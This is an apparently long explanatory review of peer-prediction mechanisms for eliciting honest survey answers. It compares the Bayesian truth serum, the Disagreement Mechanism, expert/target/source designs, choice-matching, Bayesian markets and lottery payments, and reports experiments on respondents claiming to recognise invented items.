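They chose the Hellinger divergence because it has two useful properties. Garbling the answers can only bring people's best predictions closer together, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. And its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two predictions is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. The proof needs this second property because the penalty in step 1 can lead people to move their predictions towards those of others who gave the same answer. In such an equilibrium, people don't state their best predictions,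 and the first property alone doesn't limit how far apart their statements are. (Kong and Schoenebeck give the maximum divergence as 1, but with the formula above it is 2, so some constants in their results may need adjusting.)

### How strong is the guarantee?

An equilibrium is *symmetric* if everyone uses the same strategy. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty pays every respondent strictly more than any symmetric equilibrium other than a relabelling if α/β is less than 1/(4*m*), where *m* is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, this means the penalty has more than eight times the weight of the prediction score. A symmetric equilibrium that pays almost as much as honesty must be close to a relabelling.

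The versions of Kong and Schoenebeck's paper differ on how many people are needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The 2016 version gives the number as "greater than 3" in its introduction and at least three in its theorem, and it allows any split into two non-empty groups. Three people can't be enough, because one group would have a single member and nobody to compare her with. The published version requires at least three people in each group, so the minimum is six.

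The guarantee is much weaker when people use different strategies, and it also depends on how the organiser forms the groups. The published description lets the organiser divide people arbitrarily, but the proof assumes that each person's partner is drawn at random from all the others. If people know their groups, one group can agree to say "pleased" and the other "disappointed", with each group predicting 100 percent for its own answer, and nobody gains by deviating from this agreement. With six people, the average payment is 1.2, against 0.054 for honesty, and it is still above 1 in a very large population. The organiser can prevent this by drawing the groups at random after everyone has reported.

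Even then, a small group can do well if some members always give one answer and the rest always give the other. Suppose three of six people always say "yes" and three always say "no". Each "yes" person predicts that 40 percent of the others will say yes, because two of the other five will, and each "no" person predicts 60 percent. This is an equilibrium, and it pays 0.024 on average. Honesty pays more in the camera example, but it pays only 0.0008 on a question where honest people would predict 52 or 48 percent. Even with 20 people, the split pays 0.0015, which is more than honesty pays on that question.

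The advantage of such arrangements shrinks as the group grows. The 2016 text proves that no equilibrium can pay more than 4√2 × *m*/√*n* per person above what honesty pays, where *n* is the number of respondents. This limit is loose. In the camera example, it falls to 0.054, the amount honesty pays, only when the group has about 45,000 members. The guarantee for symmetric equilibria is therefore the useful one in practice. It should be enough for a survey of strangers, who cannot arrange who will give which answer.

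### Paying for a better forecast

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, took a different approach to small groups. They used Miller and colleagues' peer prediction, but asked another respondent to make the forecasts that Miller's organiser calculated from the prior.

With three people, the mechanism has two rounds:

1. Ann, Bob and Carl each report an answer.
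2. Bob sees Ann's answer and forecasts Carl's. Carl sees Bob's and forecasts Ann's. Ann sees Carl's and forecasts Bob's.

Each person earns the score of her own forecast plus the score of the forecast made by the person who saw her answer. Ann therefore wants Bob's forecast about Carl to be accurate. Suppose Bob is pleased with the camera and Ann isn't. If she says so, Bob forecasts a 66.4 percent probability that Carl will be pleased. If she lies, he forecasts 79.5 percent, which she would consider too high if she knew Bob was pleased. She therefore expects a lower score from lying under any strictly proper scoring rule.

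This works for any finite number of answers. It doesn't require the signals to be conditionally independent or the respondents to be interchangeable, but it does require a common prior that satisfies a condition Zhang and Chen call *second-order stochastic relevance*. For any two signals Ann might have, another respondent must have some possible signal that would make their forecast for the remaining people depend on which of the two Ann had. The condition fails if everybody is certain to have seen the same thing, because Bob then already knows what Carl saw and Ann's answer can't help him predict it.

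With more than three people, the forecasts become much harder because each person must forecast the whole combination of answers from everyone except herself and the person whose answer she saw. For a yes-or-no question with ten respondents, she must give probabilities for 256 combinations. Combinations can carry information that individual answers don't. For instance, Ann might know whether two other people agree without knowing what either of them thinks.

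Zhang and Chen don't examine the dishonest equilibria, and in the camera example people score higher by colluding than by being honest. Under a quadratic rule with scores from 0 to 1, honest people average a total of 1.65 from their two scores, while people who all say "pleased" get the maximum of 2. Colluding helps because Ann receives Bob's whole score, which is highest when Carl's answer is easy to predict.

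### Expert, target and source

Schoenebeck and Yu remove this reward for predictability by subtracting the score of a forecast that the same person made earlier. They illustrate the idea with three friends, Alice, Bob and Chloe, who have watched a political debate and disagree about who won. Each friend has one of three roles:

- The *expert*, Alice, makes forecasts.
- The *target* gives the answer that Alice forecasts.
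- The *source* gives an answer that Alice sees before revising her forecast.

Bob and Chloe report their answers first, and the organiser then tosses a coin to decide which of them is the target. Suppose it is Bob. Alice forecasts his answer, sees Chloe's, and forecasts Bob's answer again. Let *q* be the probability that her first forecast gave to the answer Bob actually reported, and *q*⁺ the probability that her second forecast gave to it. The payments are:

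| Role | Source version | Target version |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | ln *q* + ln *q*⁺ | ln *q* + ln *q*⁺ |
| Target | 0 | ln *q*⁺ − ln *q* |
| Source | ln *q*⁺ − 3 ln *q* | −2 ln *q* |
| Total | 2(ln *q*⁺ − ln *q*) | 2(ln *q*⁺ − ln *q*) |

Alice receives two logarithmic scores, so she should state her true belief both times. In the source version, Chloe can't change *q*, so she does best by making *q*⁺ as accurate as possible, as in Zhang and Chen's design. In the target version, Bob's reward is the improvement in the forecast of his own answer. By the same reversal that explained the truth serum, the organiser is in effect scoring him under the logarithmic rule for a forecast of Chloe's answer, so he should be honest. Each version gives only one of Bob and Chloe a reason to be honest, so the organiser assigns their roles only after both have answered.

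Suppose Alice is pleased with the camera, and Chloe says that she is disappointed. Alice's forecast that Bob will say "disappointed" rises from 23.6 to 33.6 percent. If he does say it, the target version pays:

- Alice: ln 0.236 + ln 0.336 = −2.54
- Bob: ln 0.336 − ln 0.236 = +0.35
- Chloe: −2 ln 0.236 = +2.89

The total is 0.71. If Bob says "pleased" instead, he loses 0.14, because Chloe's answer has made Alice think this less likely.

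Bob answers before he knows what Alice or Chloe experienced. Suppose the others are honest. If Bob is disappointed, he expects +0.05 as the target from telling the truth and −0.30 from lying. If he is pleased, he expects +0.05 from telling the truth and −0.12 from lying. By the same reversal, Chloe faces the same choices when she is the source.

### Why honesty earns the most

The proof that no other equilibrium pays more in total resembles the one for the truth serum. Let A, B and C be the three people's signals, and let B̂ and Ĉ be the answers that Bob and Chloe report. In any equilibrium, Alice makes the best forecasts of what Bob will actually say, so her average improvement is the mutual information between the two answers, given what she already knows. The average total payment is twice this, and by the data-processing inequality Bob and Chloe can't raise it by garbling their signals:

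2 I(B̂; Ĉ | A) ≤ 2 I(B; C | A)

The right-hand side is the total under honesty. For the camera, this is 0.108, and the total falls to zero if either Bob or Chloe gives the same answer regardless of experience. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that the two sides are equal only if Bob and Chloe each report their answers honestly or relabel them. They assume that every combination of signals is possible and that second-order relevance holds however the roles are assigned.

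This guarantee holds even if Bob and Chloe use different strategies, so it also rules out the arrangements in which people divide up the answers. But it allows a few more relabellings than the truth serum does. Alice forecasts a particular person's answer, so Bob can swap "yes" and "no" while Chloe answers normally, as long as Alice knows about the swap.

Honesty maximises the total payoff, but not always each person's. If everyone is honest, Alice averages −1.12 as the expert and the source averages +1.17 in the target version. If everyone says "pleased", all three earn zero, so Alice would prefer collusion. The organiser can solve this by rotating all three people through every role or by drawing all the roles at random. Before the draw, each person then expects 0.036 from honesty and zero from giving a fixed answer.

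A harder problem is that friends who trust each other need not keep to an equilibrium. Suppose they agree that Bob and Chloe will say "pleased", and that Alice will first give this a probability of 1 percent and then 99 percent. Their total is 2 ln 99, about 9.2, which is 85 times their average total when honest. Alice loses 4.6, but the others gain 13.8 and can compensate her. Schoenebeck and Yu state their theorem as if it covered every set of strategies, but the proof assumes that Alice forecasts as well as she can. The organiser can reduce the friends' gain by refusing extreme forecasts, but if she allows only forecasts from 10 to 90 percent, they can still collect 4.4.

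### Asking about a hypothetical answer

The two-round procedure requires Alice to wait for Chloe's answer and then see it, which could be unacceptable in a survey about tax evasion. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid both problems by asking Alice about a hypothetical answer. The organiser draws at random from the possible answers plus one blank. If the organiser draws the blank, Alice makes an ordinary forecast of Bob's answer. If the organiser draws "disappointed", Alice forecasts Bob's answer as if Chloe had said "disappointed".

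If the supposed answer matches what Chloe really reported, Alice and Bob each receive the logarithm of the probability that Alice gave to Bob's answer. If it doesn't match, nobody receives anything. After a blank, Alice receives that logarithm, Bob pays it and Chloe receives minus twice that amount. Each of the two forecasts therefore counts one time in three for a yes-or-no question, so on average every payment is a third of its two-round value. With *m* answers, it is 1/(*m* + 1) of that value. Three people can now respond in any order, and no one sees anyone else's answer.

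Zhang and Chen's mechanism also has a one-round version, but it requires each person to give a separate forecast for every answer her neighbour might have given. Asking about only one of those answers, drawn at random, reduces this to a single forecast. Alice might still be asked an unusual question, such as "If Chloe was disappointed, how likely is Bob to say that he was pleased?" To answer, she must work out what she would learn from Chloe's disappointment beyond what she already knows from her own experience.

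For questions with several answers, Schoenebeck and Yu suggest simplifying the forecast further by asking Alice only for her probability of one randomly drawn answer. They don't give a formula for paying her. If she received the logarithm of that probability when Bob gives the drawn answer and zero otherwise, she would always state 100 percent. The organiser would also have to penalise overestimates, for instance by paying her the logarithm of the remaining probability when Bob gives a different answer.

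### The truth serum as a prediction market

Schoenebeck and Yu's target version also makes the truth serum easier to understand. They compare it to a type of prediction market designed by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's market, forecasters arrive one at a time, and each may change the current forecast of some event. When the outcome is known, each forecaster earns the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced, so she has to pay if she made the forecast worse.

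In the truth serum, the market opens with Alice's prediction of Bob's answer and closes at the share of people who actually gave that answer. In Hanson's market the forecasters would divide the gain, but the truth serum gives it to Bob as his information score. This is the target's payment, with the rest of the population treated as one large source.

The share stands in for the forecast that Alice would make after seeing everyone's answers. In a small group, the two can differ widely. Suppose Alice is pleased with the camera, and so are six of ten other buyers. A poor camera would almost never please so many, so Alice would conclude that the camera is good and forecast 80 percent for Bob, while the share is only 60 percent. The three-person design avoids this error because Alice revises her forecast herself.

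The drawback is that one person's answer improves a forecast much less than a whole population's answers do. Learning Chloe's answer improves Alice's forecast of Bob by 0.054 on average, while learning the population's answers would improve it by 0.137. The difference is larger for Picasso. As the target in a group of three, the Picasso lover expects to score only 0.014 more by telling the truth than by lying, compared with 0.28 under the truth serum, and the one-round version divides the 0.014 by three. The organiser could compensate by paying twenty times as much per unit, but this would also make the expert's possible losses twenty times as large.

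Sources and experts needn't be individuals. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest that a learning algorithm could make the forecasts, so that people would only have to answer the question. The target version suits this better because it requires only that the second forecast improve on the first, and the algorithm can base that second forecast on everybody's answers. The source version requires one person's answer to improve the forecast measurably. Either version could fail if the algorithm doesn't know what the question is about. For example, two people might agree about dramas and always disagree about comedies, and an algorithm given only their ratings would miss the pattern.

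### Choosing between the designs

All four designs in the table allow any finite number of answers, and none requires the organiser to know the prior. The last column excludes relabellings.

| Design | Smallest group | Can respondents differ in kind? | What people report | Honesty has the highest total among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum, α below 1 | Very large | No | An answer and a prediction | All equilibria |
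| Disagreement Mechanism | 6 | No | An answer and a prediction | Symmetric equilibria |
| Zhang and Chen's mechanism | 3 | Yes | An answer, then a forecast after seeing someone else's | No guarantee |
| Source and target versions | 3 | Yes | Two people answer, and the third makes conditional forecasts | All equilibria |

The first two designs have trouble with different kinds of respondents because they compare predictions as though everyone with the same signal should make the same prediction. In the three-person designs, Alice can use what she knows about each friend. If Chloe usually dislikes what Bob likes, Alice lowers her forecast for Bob when she hears that Chloe was pleased. But Alice must know who Bob and Chloe are, or at least what kind of people they are, and an anonymous survey may not allow that.

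The source and target versions seem best suited to small panels whose members know the subject, such as people grading the same essay, because Alice can read the essay before forecasting another grader's mark. Schoenebeck and Yu note that some peer-grading systems already use several rounds, so adding a second forecast would be a small change. Their designs also work for answers on a continuous scale, where honesty ties with any strategy from which Alice could recover the original answer. In a survey of a few dozen strangers, respondents would find the Disagreement Mechanism's questions easier to answer, and its weakness against prearranged roles matters less.

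Two respondents are enough if the organiser can reach people before they have their signals. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a 2021 paper by Prelec, *Bilateral Bayesian truth serum*, that uses the target's payment in this way. In the camera example, Alice's own experience would take the place of Chloe's answer. Alice could forecast Bob's answer before and after trying the camera, and Bob would be paid for the improvement in her forecast.

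### Results since 2024

The source's payment reappears in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a paper on language models. Each participant earns the amount by which its answer improves experts' forecasts of the other participants' answers, measured by logarithmic scores. Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payment, calculated before the signals arrive. This is stronger than a guarantee about the total payment because it holds for each participant separately, but it doesn't rule out ties.

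*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) replaces forecasts with trades. People decide whether to spend effort on finding their answer to a yes-or-no question, then buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of people who endorse "yes". In the paper's equilibrium, people make the effort, and those who favour "yes" trade differently from those who favour "no". A respondent has to decide only whether "yes" will be more popular than the price implies, which is easier than forecasting a friend's answer under a given assumption.

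*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes a problem that affects most designs in this literature. It arises when people judge quality on a continuous scale but may report only "high" or "low". Mechanisms that are truthful for two signals generally stop being truthful here, because someone whose judgement is near the dividing line can gain by switching her report. If the people with the most to gain switch first, the line gradually moves and "high" changes meaning. The source and target versions probably have the same problem when they offer only two answers, since their proofs assume an answer for every signal.

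Other researchers have avoided forecasts by asking about many things at once. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) asks people to compare pairs of items and aims for a guarantee like the Disagreement Mechanism's, that honesty earns at least as much as any symmetric equilibrium. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies two people who answer a series of similar questions and report only their answers. The organiser can learn from these answers how the two people's signals are related, provided the questions are independent draws from the same distribution and each person uses the same strategy throughout. Schoenebeck and Yu consider these assumptions reasonable for some crowdsourced work but likely to fail in a survey, where one question may be about Picasso and the next about the year 2100.

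## Can the reward be made simple enough for respondents to trust?

Few people could work out from the truth serum's formula that honesty is rewarded. In 2004, Prelec advised leaving out the mathematics and simply assuring respondents that telling the truth would maximise their expected score. Later researchers called this the *intimidation method*, and experiments show that the assurance changes people's answers.

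Lehmann objects that respondents must take the claim on trust. They react to the promise rather than the formula, so an organiser who made the promise but ignored the formula should get the same answers. Respondents who discover that the promise holds only under certain conditions may also stop believing what researchers tell them.

Forecasters rarely calculate their pay under a proper scoring rule either. But because they are scored against the real outcome, they do best by being honest whatever anyone else does, and the organiser can promise this without conditions. In *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, Baillon (2017) suggests promising only that a respondent who is the only one to lie can expect to earn less. This is true whenever honesty is a strict equilibrium, but respondents still can't check it. Several researchers have therefore looked for payment rules that people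 can understand for themselves.

### Sharing a score with people who agree

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2019), pay people for a task that the organiser can score, such as predicting the survey's results. A respondent's answer determines whose results she shares. She earns

λ × (her own prediction score) + (1 − λ) × (the average prediction score of others who gave her answer)

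where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The organiser pays this only if the other respondents have, between them, given every possible answer at least once. Otherwise the respondent gets zero. She can't affect this condition, because it ignores her own answer.

If the group in the camera example is very large and a prediction score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, a pleased buyer predicts that 76.4 percent will be pleased and expects a prediction score of 0.95. If she answers honestly, she shares the scores of people who made the same prediction. If she says "disappointed", she shares the scores of people who predicted 33.9 percent, which she expects to be 0.36 lower. With λ at one half, lying lowers her expected reward by 0.18.

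Like the truth serum, the rule assumes that people with the same signal make the same prediction and people with different signals make different ones. The signals need not be conditionally independent, and the group needs only two more people than there are possible answers. The rule also rewards honesty in the original hotel example, where Radanovic and Faltings's 2013 design fails, although a guest who had a great stay loses only about 0.003 by saying "fine". The assumption about predictions can be relaxed under the logarithmic rule. The predictions of two people with the same signal then only need to be closer, measured by relative entropy, than those of two people with different signals.

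Cvitanić and colleagues also suggest a remedy for questions like someone's gender, where everyone knows the frequencies. The organiser can ask for gender and favourite drink together, and have people predict how common each combination is. If nobody knows how the two are related, a woman who prefers tea learns something about the combinations from her own case.

The incentive can be much weaker than the truth serum's. With the logarithmic rule and λ at one half, the Picasso lover expects to lose 0.008 by lying, compared with 0.28 under the truth serum. Her loss is small because it depends on the gap between the two groups' predictions, which are close, at 15 percent and 9.4 percent.

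Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if everyone with the same signal behaves alike, the only strict equilibria are honesty and its relabellings. When everyone gives the same answer, some answers are missing, so nobody is paid. But the theorem doesn't establish that honesty earns the highest score. Suppose all the camera buyers toss a coin to choose their answer and predict an even split. Every answer appears, everyone's prediction is almost perfect, and each person scores nearly 1, while honest buyers average 0.88. This equilibrium isn't strict, since both answers earn the same, but it takes less effort than thinking about the question.

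Strict dishonest equilibria also exist if people with the same signal can behave differently. In a group of 100, two people could agree to say "disappointed" and the other 98 to say "pleased", whatever they thought of the camera. All of them can then predict the shares exactly and score 1. Anyone who switched answers would make the predictions less accurate for the people whose scores she would share.

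The task can be a choice instead of a prediction. A firm testing a new product could ask people to rate it and then to choose a gift from the firm's existing products. Each person receives her own choice with probability λ, and otherwise the choice of someone who gave the same rating. A respondent can see why honesty helps if she believes that people who share her opinion of the new product also share her taste in gifts. The organiser has to find a task for which people believe in such a link. Lehmann describes a survey in Warsaw that linked people's willingness to pay for solar panels to donations for reforestation. Only 54 percent of participants in a related survey thought that people who would pay more for one would also pay more for the other, and as many as 25 percent thought they would pay less.

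### Leaving out the forecast

Cvitanić and colleagues' paper combines three earlier unpublished ones, including a 2014 paper by Blake Riley on making the forecast optional. A later version appears in Riley (2016), *Essays in Information Elicitation and Market Design*. The organiser scores a respondent's own forecast and the combined forecast of others who gave the same answer, then pays her the lower of the two scores. If the other respondents don't cover every possible answer, she receives the score for her own forecast.

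A respondent can't earn more than the score of her own forecast, and she expects that score to be highest when she states her true belief. If she also answers honestly, the others who gave the same answer have made the same forecast, so comparing her forecast with theirs doesn't reduce her pay. Giving a false answer can't increase her pay and may reduce it.

The proof holds even when having a signal makes a person think it is *less* common among others. In Riley's example, eleven birdwatchers spread across a valley looking for a bird that stays within a small territory. Someone who sees it expects 5 percent of the others to have seen it, while someone who doesn't expects 10 percent. Each watcher should still report honestly, because the two groups make different forecasts.

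A respondent who leaves out her forecast receives the score of the others who gave her answer and did make a forecast. She gets the lowest possible score unless every answer was given by at least one other respondent who made a forecast. She therefore does better to include a forecast, but if she won't, she may have a reason to lie. Suppose people whose true answer is "yes" predict that 99 percent will say "yes", and people whose true answer is "no" predict 45 percent. Without a forecast, a respondent's answer affects her pay only if both answers appear among the others. If they do, a person whose true answer is "yes" might expect only 50 percent to say "yes". The "no" group's forecast is closer to that belief, so she does better to answer "no".

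Riley doesn't consider this a serious problem, because anyone clever enough to notice it would also see that making a forecast pays even more. Choice-matching avoids the problem. It pays nobody if one of the possible answers goes unchosen, so the forecasters also state what they expect when respondents choose every answer at least once. In a large survey, most people can then answer only the question, and a small group can supply the forecasts.

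Under Riley's rule, people earn the most by all giving the same answer and predicting that everyone will. Riley also offers a version in which payments sum to zero, so the group gains nothing by colluding. Miller and colleagues proposed the same remedy.

### Buying and selling the answer

Baillon's Bayesian markets don't ask for forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the organiser creates an asset whose value is the share of people who say "yes". If 60 percent do, the asset is worth 60 pence.

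1. Everyone answers the question.
2. The organiser draws a price at random between zero and one pound.
3. People who said "yes" may buy the asset at that price, and people who said "no" may sell it.
4. The organiser sells to the willing buyers only if most of the people who said "no" want to sell, and buys from the willing sellers only if most of those who said "yes" want to buy.

In the camera example, pleased buyers expect the asset to be worth 76.4 pence and disappointed ones expect 33.9 pence. At a price of 50 pence, both groups want to trade and expect a profit. A pleased person who says "disappointed" may only sell, and she would want to sell only above 76.4 pence. At such a price, none of the people who said "pleased" would buy, so the organiser would not trade with her. She therefore earns nothing by lying, but if she is honest she expects to earn half the square of the gap between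 the two valuations in pounds, or about 9 pence.

Like the truth serum, the market relies on people who hold an opinion expecting it to be more common than other people do, and its proof also assumes a common prior. A respondent only decides whether the price is too high or too low, so she doesn't have to put a number on her belief. She can also calculate her own payment once the survey closes. Lehmann points out that the market is really a bet with the organiser, who sets the price and takes the other side of every trade.

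If everyone gives the same answer, one side of the market is empty and nobody trades. Baillon concludes that no such equilibrium exists among people who take part only when they expect a profit. Swapping "yes" and "no" is still an equilibrium and pays the same as honesty. Baillon doesn't compare honesty with every other possibility, but in a very large group, any mixture of true and false answers makes the share of "yes" depend less on the state, which brings the two groups' valuations closer together. The gap between those valuations limits what anyone can earn, so no equilibrium in such a group pays more than honesty. In this respect the market does better than choice-matching, because people who all toss coins agree on the asset's value and have no reason to trade.

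A group that can enforce a secret agreement could still exploit the organiser, who subsidises the trades. Suppose 99 percent agree to say "yes" and 1 percent agree to say "no" and sell at a loss. The group would make an average of 48 pence per person and could use some of that to compensate the sellers.

The market also pays little when the two groups' beliefs are similar. For Picasso, the groups value the asset at 15 and 9.4 pence. A random price falls between these values only about one time in eighteen, and the expected profit from honesty is 0.15 pence per one-pound asset. An organiser could draw prices from that range more often if she knew roughly where the valuations lay, but this would require some knowledge of the prior.

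For questions with more than two answers, Baillon suggests dividing people into groups and asking each group about one answer, such as "Was your stay fine?" This can fail in the original hotel example, where guests with great stays expect more fine stays than guests with fine stays do. Some guests who would honestly answer "no" therefore value the asset more than those who would honestly answer "yes", so the proof no longer applies. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) develops Bayesian markets into a mechanism that also combines people's answers into a prediction about events that will never be resolved.

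For groups as small as four people, Baillon bases each person's asset on the answers of three others and cancels the trade if those three agree.

### Betting on which item will do better

An even simpler bet is possible when there are several similar things to ask about. Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, give the example of a call centre that wants to know whether customers were satisfied. Each customer bets on whether the employee she spoke to will have a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee chosen at random, and she gets a fixed prize if she is right. Betting on "higher" counts as saying she was satisfied.

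The rates can come from an outside source, such as published film reviews, in which case there is no game between respondents. They can also come from the other respondents' bets. Suppose Ann and Bob buy one camera while Carl and Dan buy another, and people initially have the same expectations of both. Ann wins with "higher" if Bob bets "higher" and Carl bets "lower", and she wins with "lower" if they do the reverse. If Bob and Carl bet the same way, Ann wins nothing. If everyone else is honest, her chances of winning are:

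| Ann's signal | She bets "higher" | She bets "lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 31% | 14% |
| Disappointed | 14% | 39% |

In the truth serum, an answer has to be more common than people predicted. Here, the second camera replaces the prediction because it represents what people expected before they had any experience. Ann compares her camera with another from the same range, so it doesn't matter whether most cameras please their buyers.

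People needn't share a prior. They may disagree about how often cameras please people, as long as each person expects the same of every camera and thinks her own experience is stronger evidence about her camera than about the other one. The bet between Ann's two options also assumes that the two cameras' ratings are independent. These conditions rule out many survey questions. The method wouldn't work for a question about Picasso, because people already expect him to be more popular than most painters, or for one about the year 2100, because there is no collection of interchangeable questions about it. The method also handles only yes-or-no signals.

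Baillon and Xu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, but they don't rule out others. If everybody bets the same way, the ratings tie and nobody wins. But if Ann and Bob always bet "higher" while Carl and Dan always bet "lower", all four are certain to win. Baillon and Xu describe this as something a coalition could do, but it is also a strict equilibrium, since anyone who switched would lose the prize. The organiser can make such a scheme harder to arrange by not telling people which item theirs will be compared with. Baillon and Xu suggest making the payments sum to zero.

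They also consider bets on which item's rating will exceed a threshold. Everyone can win these bets by backing their own item, so the organiser has to withhold the prize when both ratings reach the maximum.

### Prizes and losses

The proofs for the truth serum and most later designs assume that people want the highest possible *average* score. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a slightly lower average with less variation. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure of rain and is paid by the quadratic rule, but values money by its square root, so that each extra pound matters less to her than the last. She does best by reporting about 74 percent, because a report closer to 50 percent reduces the difference between her possible payments.

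A prize for the highest scorers encourages the opposite. Frank and colleagues promised a 50-cent bonus to the third of respondents with the highest information scores. For example, suppose we change the probability that Prelec's coin is fair to 0.6. The organiser ranks people by their total scores at α = 1, gives a bonus to the top third and breaks ties at random. Everyone except the respondent we are considering is honest.

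A respondent who sees heads now thinks there is a 43 percent chance that the coin is fair. If she is honest, she wins nothing when the coin is fair, because everyone who saw tails scores higher. If the coin always lands heads, everyone ties and she has a one-in-three chance of the bonus, so her overall chance is 19 percent. If she instead reports tails and predicts an even split, she ties with the top scorers when the coin is fair and has a two-in-three chance of the bonus, which raises her overall chance to 29 percent. The lie still scores minus infinity if the coin always lands heads, but she loses only the chance of a bonus. It would be true to tell her that honesty maximises her expected score, but following that advice would make her less likely to win the bonus.

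*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) sets a stricter standard to deal with such cases. Honesty must give a respondent at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching *every* possible score, assuming the others are honest:

P(honest score ≥ *t*) ≥ P(score from any other strategy ≥ *t*), for every *t*

When this holds, the honest score *stochastically dominates* the others. Honesty is then a best reply for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whether she avoids risk, seeks it or only wants to pass some threshold.

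The Peer Truth Serum doesn't meet this standard. If 10 percent of the published answers are "yes", a match on "yes" pays 10 and a match on "no" pays 1.11. Someone who doesn't rank Picasso first expects to earn 1.01 from an honest "no" and 0.94 from a false "yes". But only the false answer gives her a chance of earning 10, so lying is the better choice if she needs more than 1.11 to win a bonus.

Baillon and Xu's bets do meet it, under their assumptions, because there is only one prize. A respondent either wins the prize or doesn't, and so can only want a better chance of winning.

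### Turning scores into lottery tickets

An organiser can give other designs this property by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. If scores can't fall below L or rise above H, a respondent with score S wins with probability

(S − L) / (H − L)

A respondent's overall chance of winning rises in proportion to her expected score, so whatever maximises her expected score also maximises her chance of winning the prize. Miller and colleagues had already proposed this for people who dislike risk. The 2025 paper extends the argument to anyone who prefers a higher score. The argument requires respondents to care only about their overall chance of winning, not about how the organiser arrives at it.

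The robust truth serum's total score is always between 0 and 2, so the organiser can halve it and use the result as the respondent's probability of winning a prize. In the camera example, a false answer then lowers a pleased buyer's chance of winning by about six percentage points. Riley describes another version that fixes the cost in advance by offering a single prize for the whole group. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning it and gains or loses some of that chance according to the scores.

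But luck now has a large effect on who gets paid. Two people with the same score may receive different rewards, and someone who answered carelessly may win. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* measures this problem using a design's *sensitivity*, which is how much the average score responds to effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Replacing payment for agreement on 100 questions with a single lottery reduces sensitivity to a tenth of its previous value. Holding a separate lottery for each batch of questions restores some of the lost sensitivity, but a survey with one question can't be divided into batches.

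The truth serum's scores don't fit the formula directly. They use logarithms, so they have no lowest or highest value for the organiser to use as L and H.

She could limit the scores by adjusting extreme predictions, as Radas and Prelec do. With 100 respondents, predictions kept between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, and α = 1, scores would run from roughly −11 to +7. Most of this range would cover scores that almost never occur, so ordinary differences in score would hardly change anyone's chance of winning. The Picasso lover's advantage of 0.28 from telling the truth would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of winning. Narrower limits would strengthen the incentive to tell the truth, but they would also distort the honest predictions of people who believe an answer is very rare.

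## What happened when people and language models were rewarded this way?

People often answer differently when they hear that honesty will earn them more, but few experiments show that the truth serum's score is the cause. In a typical experiment, respondents read that an algorithm will reward honest answers, can win extra money, and have to predict what others will say. Any of these might affect their answers, so interpreting a result requires knowing which of them also applied to the comparison group.

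### Recognising things that don't exist

On most questions that suit the truth serum, researchers can't check whether a reward has made people more honest. Weaver and Prelec made this possible by asking people whether they recognised various names and terms, a third of which were invented. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented one was wrong, whether out of vanity, carelessness or confusion.

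In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities said whether they recognised each of 72 items. One group read that a scoring method published in *Science* rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would each receive $25. The comparison group was asked to be honest, and a random third of them each received $25. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

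In the second experiment, 117 students worked through 60 items online. The truth-serum group received a payment for each answer in proportion to the answer's information score, and saw it immediately. The comparison group received a flat 25 cents per item. The bonus for recognising an item was also 25 cents. The table shows the percentage of items that people claimed to recognise.

| Group | Invented items, first experiment | Real items, first experiment | Invented items, second experiment | Real items, second experiment |
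|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 20% | 58% | 24% | 58% |
| Comparison, with bonus for recognising | 42% | 71% | 55% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 57% | 13% | 54% |
| Truth serum, with bonus for recognising | 14% | 57% | 16% | 56% |

The truth-serum groups claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the comparison group, even when they could earn a bonus by exaggerating. They recognised almost as many real items, so they had not simply become reluctant to say yes.

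In the first experiment, the promise must have changed people's answers. They saw their scores only at the end, so the scores couldn't have influenced them, and the prize can't explain the difference because both groups had a one-in-three chance of $25. The prediction task can't explain it in either experiment, because everyone made predictions. Part of the change was probably extra care, since the truth-serum groups spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire.

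The scores would have supported the promise in the truth-serum group without the bonus, where claiming to recognise an invented item had an average information score of −0.99, against +0.34 for denying it. When Weaver and Prelec scored the comparison group that earned a bonus for recognising items, a false claim averaged +0.23 and an honest denial +0.08, so paying these people by their scores would have rewarded lying. They exaggerated more than they expected one another to, which made the false claims surprisingly common. Weaver and Prelec suggest that they had convinced themselves they weren't exaggerating, and so didn't expect others to do it.

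Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. In the second experiment, 54 percent of the truth-serum group without the bonus claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 percent claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film. The comparison group's figures were about the same. A respondent who sincerely believes she has heard of the film is already answering honestly, so the truth serum gives her no reason to change her answer.

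Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. Those who had signed the oath claimed to know 52 percent of the invented items, compared with 21 percent in the truth-serum group. But the oath-takers lost no money by exaggerating, while the truth-serum group had read that exaggerating would lose them money. The experiment had no group without either treatment, so it can't show whether the oath helped.

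### The score without the promise

If the score itself encourages honesty, people should become more honest as they see what their answers earn. In the second experiment, this happened in the truth-serum group that also earned a bonus for recognising items. Their chance of claiming to know an invented item fell by 0.3 percentage points with each preceding item, or about 18 points over the whole questionnaire. Weaver and Prelec found no such trend in the truth-serum group without the bonus, perhaps because its members had accepted the promise from the start.

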